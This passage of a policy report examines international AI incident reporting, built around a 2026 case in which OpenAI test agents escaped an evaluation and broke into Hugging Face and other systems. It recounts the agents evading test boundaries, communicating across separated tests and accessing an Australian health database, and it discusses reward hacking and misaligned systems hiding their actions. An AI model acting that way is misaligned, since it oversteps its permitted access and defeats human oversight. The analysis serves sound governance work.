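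The boundary between civilian and military uses would be hard to apply to incident data. The same model can serve both kinds of customer, and the first signs of an intrusion may not reveal whether it was a failed company test, a crime or a state operation. The Panel would have to find out before it knew whether it could study the case. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could call an incident military, and the Panel would have no means of checking. The Hugging Face break-in did not raise this difficulty, because OpenAI identified it within days as the result of its own commercial research.

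### The first brief on an incident

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for thematic briefs. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was instead about the Hugging Face break-in. An advance unedited version appeared on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the break-in began and less than four weeks after OpenAI's long technical report, which is fast for a scientific assessment by experts from so many countries.

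The Panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research and the outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. It related the agents' conduct to known problems in training, including reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and reward tampering, in which the model interferes with the scoring itself. The Panel concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what people intended, find loopholes and hide their actions.

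The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one might occur, and a single incident could not support such an estimate. One incident can show that a type of failure is possible outside a laboratory and how it developed, but it provides little evidence of how often such failures occur. The Panel noted the wider problem that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

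This is a stronger argument for pooling reports of some incidents than of others. Harm to users can occur anywhere, so one country's records will miss a lot. Failures during the development of frontier models occur in far fewer places. According to the Panel's July figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. If the American government required its companies to report such failures, it could learn of a large share of them without the UN's help. Other governments could not, even though the agents might break into systems on their territory.

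The trial succeeded largely because OpenAI published a detailed account and let METR's investigators into its offices. The Panel could not have compelled it to do either. From Hugging Face's notice of 16 July alone, the Panel could have described little more than an attack by an unidentified agent. Because the Panel depends on companies to disclose their failures, its briefs would also over-represent the more open companies and make them look worse than those that keep quiet.

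The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stayed within its mandate by reviewing practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, without recommending any of them. In its accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Panel member Qinghua Lu names incident reporting among the practices that other sectors have used to manage risk. She adds that these may not be enough for agents that become more capable and harder to monitor. Requests for specific action had to be made separately, and Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio made one to the Security Council in the same week.

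### The dispute over the brief

The sharpest criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), three researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they ask why the Panel chose this incident over all others and why it treated the case as a problem of AI agents. They see a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve agents. They argue that by presenting it as a new kind of risk, the Panel drew attention away from the people who built the system and from their incentives to neglect security.

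The choice of case is fairly easy to defend. A panel that reviews existing evidence needs an incident with plenty of it, and two companies had published accounts of this one and outside investigators had examined one of them. The case also crossed from one company to another, which is where national or company-level oversight is most likely to fall short. But the best-documented incident may be neither typical nor especially harmful. The Panel would need a much wider supply of reports to choose cases on better grounds.

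The argument over cause is harder to settle. Tucker and colleagues maintain that the system did not technically fail, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and leave the rules weak. They object to the brief's statement that "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is JFrog's software for storing and sharing code packages) because it blames the agents instead of the company. In their view, the brief acknowledges the need for several layers of protection but then concentrates on alignment, technical controls and loss of control.

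The Panel acknowledged the company's part. In its press release, it gave the "immediate lesson" as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". A note in the brief, which the critics quote, traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". However, the Panel's press release describes the possibility that training gives agents goals of their own as the graver concern, so the critics are right about the emphasis.

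The critics' account also has a gap. Even if OpenAI is entirely to blame, other developers need to know how ordinary training produced agents that broke out of a test, because they train models in similar ways. A useful incident report has to cover both the model and the decisions people made, such as the staff's advice, after the June alert, that the test could continue. If a report form had a field for the system's behaviour but none for staff decisions, every report would have the bias that worries the critics.

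Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found a similar bias in the Preliminary Report's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's version describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio also quotes a sentence from the same report that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so the Panel was at least inconsistent. The OECD's separate definition of an AI incident is the better starting point for collecting incidents, because it covers the development and use of a system as well as its malfunction.

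The critics also object to how the Panel interpreted the agents' writing. The Panel explains in a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But according to Tucker and colleagues, elsewhere in the brief the Panel compares the agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and says that agents "willingly" accepted a loss to benefit the group. The critics regard the agents' writing only as plausible output given the training data and context, and warn against reading intentions into it.

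This is good advice for anyone who writes an incident report. The Panel had made a related point in July, writing that a model's written reasoning is useful only if it is faithful to what the model is doing. But an investigator cannot ignore the messages, whatever they reveal about motives, because agents used them to communicate between tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate. A careful report would record the agents' actions from system logs, quote their messages separately and label any explanation of motive as an interpretation.

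Tucker and colleagues would start with liability as a remedy. The Panel described civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, but it raised difficulties about proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues reply that corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient reason to act, and that relying on it would avoid the disputed claims about catastrophe. Even a reader who thinks human extinction by AI is absurd could accept this argument. It is less useful as a guide to what the Panel should have done, because the Panel is not allowed to prescribe a legal remedy and cannot order anyone to produce the documents that a court would need to decide who was at fault.

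The critics also object that the Panel's structure is opaque. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the Panel had not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. According to the Panel, the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. That addresses concerns about political interference, but not about reliance on companies for evidence. Outsiders could compare the conclusions in the Panel's September brief with the accounts published by OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR. If the Panel accepted confidential reports, outsiders could not check its conclusions this way, and the Panel would need much stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the resolution provides.

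## What have governments been asked to do at the UN, and how have they answered?

In 2026 Costa Rica, the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three AI companies each asked UN members for some form of common incident reporting. Governments have responded most clearly outside the UN. The United States and China agreed to open their own channel for AI incidents, and the United Kingdom plans to raise incident reporting in the G20, a group of large economies. At the UN, the United States opposes any global governance of AI.

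### What the Global Dialogue can produce

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a yearly meeting for exchanging good practice and fostering common approaches. The meeting cannot impose obligations on anyone. It is open to every member state, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part.

It usually produces a summary by the two ambassadors who chair it. Governments do not vote on the summary, and a proposal in it commits nobody, not even the government that made it. According to a United Nations transcript, the organisers in Geneva said that the thematic sessions could raise "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs to consider. A delegation that wanted incident reporting could therefore hope, at best, to have it included in the summary, where later negotiators might see it.

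### Incidents at the Geneva session

More than 3,000 people took part in the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

In the discussion of safe AI, Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", the least that countries need in common for their separate rules to work together. According to an automatic transcript by the United Nations, it wanted governments to make progress before the 2027 session on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, interoperable incident reporting and evaluation methods in several languages. None of this would need a new organisation. Each country could keep its own reporting law but record events in a form that others could read, which is also the purpose of the OECD's 29 criteria.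 The reports would stay in each country unless governments separately agreed to exchange them.

Governments can learn little at such a meeting about a problem that is still unfolding. The session opened the day after OpenAI's near miss of 5 July and closed two weeks before the company published its first account of it.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

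- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular
- the need for cooperation, because no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Incident reporting is not one of the four, although it would fit under the last. Most countries have no frontier AI company, so their delegations were probably more concerned about access to the technology than about failures in foreign laboratories. The co-chairs also noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). A reporting office would be one such form.

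Experts at an event around the Geneva session were more encouraging. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted the launch of a study comparing eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, the European Union and India. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the study found that the jurisdictions' efforts to reduce AI risks converge in several areas, including incident reporting. Similar policies can still lead to very different reporting. The European Commission learned of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, but the event fell below California's reporting threshold.

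### The second session and the 2027 review

The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as co-chairs.

They have a harder task than their predecessors. Besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. A common understanding would still not be binding, but it would carry more weight than a summary by two ambassadors because governments themselves would have agreed to it. It would also be harder to get, because UN consultations of this kind usually work by consensus and one determined government can keep a subject out.

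Under this calendar, supporters of incident reporting would need to get the subject into the consultations by the spring, keep it in the common understandings, and persuade the General Assembly to act on it at the review. The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, recommends that the co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide the consultations. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious starting point.

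### Four requests to the Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security. France held the monthly presidency in September 2026 and convened ministers on 23 September to discuss frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise that could be used for harm in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

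On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, this incident involved an American company's system and a foreign government's records. An international duty to notify would matter most in such cases, because the affected government has no authority over the company's home regulator.

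Four guests briefed the ministers. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, told them that AI agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The definition would have to come first, because reports based on different definitions can't usefully be added together.

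Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities and threats. He was mainly asking for warnings. A secure channel might have shortened the confusion in July, but only if OpenAI had used it after the near miss of 5 July, before the company knew of any victim.

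Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted much wider disclosure and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces are very useful for learning, and outsiders could use them to check a company's own explanation, but they can also contain stolen passwords and working methods of attack. They are also long. Stanciuc notes that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Altman's secure channels and Delangue's shared traces would need different rules on who may read what, and a single "shared reporting mechanism" would have to accommodate both.

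Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, placed incidents within a larger programme. He proposed cooperation in three areas:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- systems of evaluation and verification, so that states could assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a notification system for incidents "significant to global security"

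An evaluation measures what a model can do under test, ideally before release, while a notification informs governments of what a model has done. The Hugging Face break-in blurred this distinction because the agents escaped during an evaluation. A testing standard would therefore have to cover the security of the test environment as well as the model's score, and a notification rule that exempted events during tests would not have applied to the break-in.

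Amodei's threshold is also high. The Hugging Face break-in might not count as significant to global security, and the near miss before it would have been even less likely to count. A high threshold would make the system easier for governments to accept, but it would leave out many smaller failures they could learn from.

The executives had their own reasons for these requests. Common standards would bind their competitors too, and asking governments to build a reporting system requires little of a company until the system exists. Bengio similarly criticized their claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, telling the Council that the race was "the product of choices". Companies also have a choice about reporting, since no UN rule stops OpenAI or Anthropic from telling an affected government about an incident now.

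### How the permanent members answered

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarises the positions of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). In its account, only the British minister spoke of AI accidents, and no permanent member took up the proposals for a reporting system.

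**France** went furthest in calling for international rules. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and build a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A global mechanism could include incident reporting, but in the press accounts, Barrot does not ask for it or say whether the safeguards would involve inspections like the IAEA's.

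**The United Kingdom** came closest to discussing incident reporting. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that governments must make AI companies transparent and guard better against AI accidents. Incident reporting would serve both aims, but he did not mention a duty to report or who would receive the reports. He planned to pursue a single set of global safety standards through the G20, which the United Kingdom chairs in 2027.

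**China** called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework. That position could allow for a reporting body, but it falls short of an offer to give one information about Chinese companies.

**Russia** accepted that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. This position could fit a system in which companies report to a national authority and the state decides what to report internationally, but it would not fit one in which companies report directly to a UN office.

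**The United States** opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI's development or using a new global governance structure to "constrain it", and warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Donald Trump had said that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

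The American position had been much the same for a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Kratsios told a Security Council meeting in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". A month earlier, the United States had let the General Assembly create the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote. In February 2026, however, the Assembly approved the appointment of the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

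Kratsios's statements concern control and governance, which a list of incidents need not involve. An office that only received voluntary notifications could not pause a model or set a standard. But an administration that voted against the members of a scientific panel with no powers would probably still see such an office as the start of the drift Kratsios described.

Interest in AI has spread widely among other governments. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, compared with five delegations four years earlier. These figures measure attention to AI, not how many governments would report an incident.

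### What the Assembly and the Council could create

The General Assembly could create a voluntary reporting system over American objections, because each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly can set up new bodies, as it did with the Panel, and ask the Secretary-General to run a register. It set up a similar register for major conventional arms, to which governments have been able to report their imports and exports each year since the early 1990s. The Assembly cannot oblige a state to report. It could adopt the text of a treaty that requires reporting, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

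A smaller step would be a directory of officials to contact about AI incidents. The UN already has one for cyber security, so that a government facing an attack can find the right person in another country. States discussed that directory in July 2026 at the first substantive meeting of a new permanent forum, described in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired the meeting two weeks after co-chairing the Global Dialogue. A directory for AI incidents, or an AI entry in the existing one, would cost little and would not require governments to agree on a definition first. But it would not collect incident reports, so nobody could use it to find patterns across incidents.

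The Security Council has stronger powers, since its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2004 its resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, and set up a committee to which states report their progress. The Council could in principle require states to report serious AI incidents in the same way. It would first have to treat such incidents as a matter of international peace and security, which is easier to argue for an AI-assisted biological weapon than for a break-in at a software company. At least nine of the 15 members would have to vote in favour, and any permanent member could veto the resolution. After the statements of 23 September, an American veto seems likely and a Russian one quite possible.

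Council members can also issue statements in smaller groups. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses a joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December 2025. Such a group could publish its own rules for exchanging incident reports and invite others to join. These would not be Council rules, but no country could veto them.

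### New proposals outside the UN

The United States and China reached a narrower agreement within days of the Council meeting. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI. They scheduled the dialogue for November. Their economic officials had previously discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security.

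The announcements did not settle which incidents would count or how quickly a government would have to report them. The most obvious use for the channel is to prevent misunderstandings, because an intrusion by escaped AI agents can look like an attack by a foreign state. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington could use the channel to explain that the company had lost control of a test. Washington could do so only if the company had told it about the incident, which federal law does not generally require.

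The agreement complicates the debate at the UN. It weakens the argument that incident information is too sensitive for rival powers to exchange, since the two largest rivals have agreed to exchange some. It also gives both a private alternative to a UN system. Australia, for example, would learn nothing through this channel about an AI agent in its health database.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal, calling for a "Manchester Compact" on AI to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact. One is that developers tell governments and the public about risks and are "quick to report incidents". Another is that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, so the proposal combines reporting with some verification.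 The other two concern human control of AI and its use for good.

Burnham did not name an international body to receive the reports. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the reports would have to go to national authorities or to an organisation outside the group. British law does not yet offer much of an example. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promised to pass, would require essential services such as hospitals and energy companies to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours. It would not require a developer to report an attack merely because its escaped agents were responsible.

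The details of the plan are still to come. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Foreign Office promised its full list of priorities after the summit, in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both countries belong to the G20. Moving the discussion there removes the formal veto, but the G20 works by consensus, so American consent is still needed.

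## How does the IAEA handle nuclear incident reports?

The IAEA receives nuclear incident reports through several separate systems. States that have joined a 1986 treaty must warn one another of an accident that could spread radiation across a border. States voluntarily report lesser failures at nuclear plants and lost or stolen radioactive material. The agency's well-known inspectors work in another system, safeguards, and do not audit accident reports. "An IAEA for AI" could therefore mean any of five different arrangements.

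| System | Duty to report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Binding on its parties | An accident whose radiation could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith" | Countries that may be affected and the IAEA, which informs the rest |
| International Reporting System for Operating Experience | Voluntary | An event at a nuclear power plant with lessons for other countries | None for the full report | Technical experts with passwords |
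| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | Voluntary | An event at level 2 or above, or one of international public interest | None that binds | Anyone |
| Incident and Trafficking Database | Voluntary | Loss, theft, smuggling or discovery of radioactive material | A target of 24 hours | Participating states, and in part international organisations |
| Safeguards | Binding under each state's agreement | Regular accounts of nuclear material, and any suspected loss | Set by the agreement | IAEA safeguards staff |

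### The duty to warn other countries

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, where staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet news agency published a statement of a few sentences. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to report the accident sooner.

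Governments agreed on the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) within five months of the Chernobyl accident. It opened for signature on 26 September and came into force on 27 October, 30 days after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway accepted it. It had 134 parties by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025).

A party must notify when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty covers accidents involving private companies under the state's jurisdiction and any reactor "wherever located", including those on naval submarines. Parties do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons but may do so voluntarily. This boundary is based on types of equipment, which makes it easier to apply than the UN Panel's exclusion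 of everything military.

The state first reports the nature, time and place of the accident "forthwith", either directly to the countries at risk or through the IAEA. It then promptly sends whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, the monitoring results and the steps it is taking to protect people. It does not have to wait until its information is complete. Each party names a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that AI companies send a simple notice first and the details later.

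The IAEA has little power under the Convention beyond passing on messages. It cannot demand a notification or inspect the site to verify one. The Convention requires states to notify "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened judges first whether it could matter to other countries. An affected country may ask questions, which that state must answer "as far as is reasonably practicable". Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

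### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

An earthquake and tsunami cut the power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, and Japanese officials were in touch with the IAEA's emergency centre the same day. But the reports that followed were inadequate, and Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Japanese director general, publicly asked his country for faster and fuller information and flew to Tokyo within a week. In April the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of weakly radioactive water into the Pacific, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan had to notify South Korea only if the water could affect safety abroad, and Japan was the first to judge whether it could.

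Part of the delay arose because Japanese engineers could not get near the reactors for days, so they could not have described the damage accurately even if they had wanted to. OpenAI likewise had to add to its first account of the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2011 the IAEA's members adopted an action plan that asked the agency to analyse the likely course of an emergency as well as relay information about it.

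The Convention was much less useful in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments to share their measurements and say whether they knew of a release. Dozens sent data, but none acknowledged being the source. French scientists used weather records to trace the cloud to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service found raised levels in the southern Urals, near the Mayak plant, which reprocesses spent fuel. Russian authorities denied that Mayak was responsible, but in 2019 a large international group of scientists concluded that it probably was.

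It isn't certain that any state broke the Convention. The concentrations that reached the rest of Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so a government could argue that the release had no safety significance abroad and didn't require notification. The IAEA could collect and compare measurements, but the Convention gave it no right to visit Mayak.

Even so, the physical evidence narrowed the search to one region within weeks. Hugging Face had nothing like a wind map to trace the agents to their source, and relied on OpenAI to identify them as its own.

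### Learning from power plants

Most failures at nuclear plants release nothing across a border, so they never come under the Convention. Countries share them mainly through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a branch of the OECD, started the system in 1978, and the IAEA opened it to its own members with nuclear power programmes in 1983. The two agencies have run it jointly since then.

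Each country appoints a co-ordinator, who decides whether an event is of international interest. The NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes how such events are then reported. If the information is urgent, the co-ordinator can circulate a short preliminary report within a month. The main report describes the event, assesses its consequences and gives the causes, repairs and lessons. It also includes codes that make it searchable. The guidelines encourage countries to report near misses and other minor events, because a small fault can be an early sign of a serious one.

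Reporting is voluntary. A separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, requires its parties to collect and analyse operating experience and to share important lessons through existing channels, but lets them decide which events are important. In 2022 the system had 37 participating countries, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. Related systems had 36 countries for fuel-cycle facilities and 62 for research reactors.

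Only users with a professional need get a password to read the incident reports. The NEA and IAEA say that excluding the public "encourages openness within the nuclear community". They instead publish general lessons every few years. This arrangement has kept reports coming for more than four decades, and the Royal Society's workshop wanted the same one for near misses at AI companies.

Countries file few reports, however. By 2020 the database contained more than 4,300, and countries were adding about 80 a year, down from a peak of 231 in 1985. With over 400 reactors in operation, that is roughly one report a year for every five reactors. The NEA and IAEA warn that neither the number of reports nor a change in it shows how safe plants are. Unlike the compilers of AI incident databases, who do not know how many AI systems are in use, the agencies know how many plants there are. But they receive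 only the reports that each co-ordinator chooses to send.

The NEA and IAEA sort the reports into three overlapping categories: human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. Of the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, 153 involved human performance. Management failures include poor supervision and pressure to keep up production. An AI form with the same categories would cover the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour, a balance that Tucker and colleagues found missing from the Panel's brief.

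The system's effect on safety is harder to establish. The two agencies credit shared experience with numerous improvements to equipment, procedures and training, but they also found that similar events kept recurring. Countries had evidently not always acted on the lessons, and the system does not require them to.

A reporting system like this can be small. The co-ordinators and technical committee met near Paris in autumn 2025, with 35 people attending from 23 countries, the European Commission and the IAEA, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025). They heard more than 20 presentations on recent events.

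### A scale for the public

The best-known product of nuclear reporting is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. The IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009) explains that experts convened by the IAEA and the NEA developed the scale in 1990 to communicate the safety significance of events. Level 0 is for events of no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each step up is about ten times as severe. The AERB's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a summary by India's nuclear regulator, gives Chernobyl and Fukushima as the examples of level 7.

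According to the European Nuclear Society, raters consider an event's impact on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radiation, and on "defence in depth", the successive layers of protection against an accident. The defence-in-depth criterion means an event can receive a rating even if nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. In May 2026 Spain rated an event at its Cofrentes plant at level 2 because valves on the main steam lines had been out of service for longer than the plant's rules allow. OpenAI's near miss of 5 July could have received a rating on an AI scale with a similar criterion.

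The country where an event occurs rates it on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Almost 80 states have appointed a national officer for this, and the IAEA encourages them to post events rated level 2 or above on a public website. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates events and sends the ratings to the IAEA. The NRC's *Event scale* states that American plant operators do not have to use the scale.

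Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 a week after the earthquake and to 7 after a month. Such ratings are unsuitable for deciding whether to evacuate, and an AI scale would be just as unreliable in the first days of an incident.

Events can take months to appear on the IAEA's website, so it is not a warning system. The IAEA's list of events in November 2026 included a theft of medical isotopes in Mexico that the Mexican regulator had posted within three days. An American worker's excessive radiation dose in July took eight weeks to appear, and a British case from October 2025 took more than nine months. Part of the delay may have come before the problem was discovered, since routine health checks revealed the British case. National authorities are responsible for what they post.

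### Lost and stolen material

The IAEA set up the Incident and Trafficking Database in 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. The database covers radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be, as well as failed thefts and attempts to pass off harmless material as nuclear.

States that participate in the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) have no duty to report, according to the agency's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023). The database's terms encourage them to send information within 24 hours if possible, but they seldom manage it. The official who files the report has to gather facts from police, customs, regulators and hospitals, and the police may be discussing the case only with a prosecutor. An AI office would face the same obstacle. Hugging Face took its complaint to law enforcement, and criminal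 investigators do not automatically inform the officials who track AI safety.

The IAEA deals with secrecy by dividing each report into two parts. Part 1 gives basic facts such as the date, the place, the type of incident, the material and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 is a narrative of the incident. Other participating states normally receive both parts, but the reporting state can withhold the narrative until ready to release it. International organisations receive only Part 1, and the public gets yearly statistics. A state outside the programme may submit a report but cannot read other states' reports, which gives it a reason to join.

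In 2024, 32 of the 145 states participating in this arrangement reported incidents, according to the IAEA. In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, according to NucNet. The IAEA attributed the rise to states reporting older cases late. Many of the states that reported nothing may have had nothing to report, but outsiders can't distinguish them from states that had incidents but didn't report them.

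Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, nearly 8% of which had a known or probable link to trafficking or malicious use. The rest were mostly cases of unclear intent, carelessness or loss. The IAEA groups reports by their connection with trafficking, and one group is for cases where the intent is undetermined. AI incidents would need such a group too, at least until investigators had traced the source of an intrusion.

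The IAEA says the database is not an alert system. For emergencies, governments use a separate secure website that operates around the clock. Reporting to the database also does not fulfill a state's duties under the Early Notification Convention or its safeguards agreement, so one theft can require several reports to different parts of the agency.

### What safeguards inspectors look for

Safeguards are meant to reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under a safeguards agreement. NTI's *IAEA Safeguards Reaching Safeguards Conclusions* counted 176 such states in 2020. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements that cover only the facilities they offer. Three countries outside the treaty have narrower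 agreements for particular sites or materials.

Plant operators measure and record their nuclear material, and the national authority sends these records to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit to compare the records with what is there. They count fuel assemblies, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. They are looking for a significant shortfall, which for plutonium means 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb.

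An inspector who visited a reactor a month after a near miss would count the fuel, find it complete and have no reason to ask about the near miss. The inspection also would not reveal whether the operator had sent a misleading account of it to the reporting system for power plants. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. A country could receive that conclusion in a year when it had a serious accident, because the conclusion concerns only how nuclear material is used.

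Incident reporting and inspection overlap in one limited case. Under the standard agreement, a state must send a "special report" without delay if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material, and the IAEA may inspect to verify the report. These reports concern missing material, not the safety of the plant.

The original agreements had a serious weakness because inspectors mostly visited sites the state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons while its declared material was under inspection. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept. It gives the agency more information about a country's nuclear activities and access to more locations, which significantly improves its ability to verify peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering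 International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Inspectors can ask to enter buildings at short notice and take swabs to check for traces of undeclared work.

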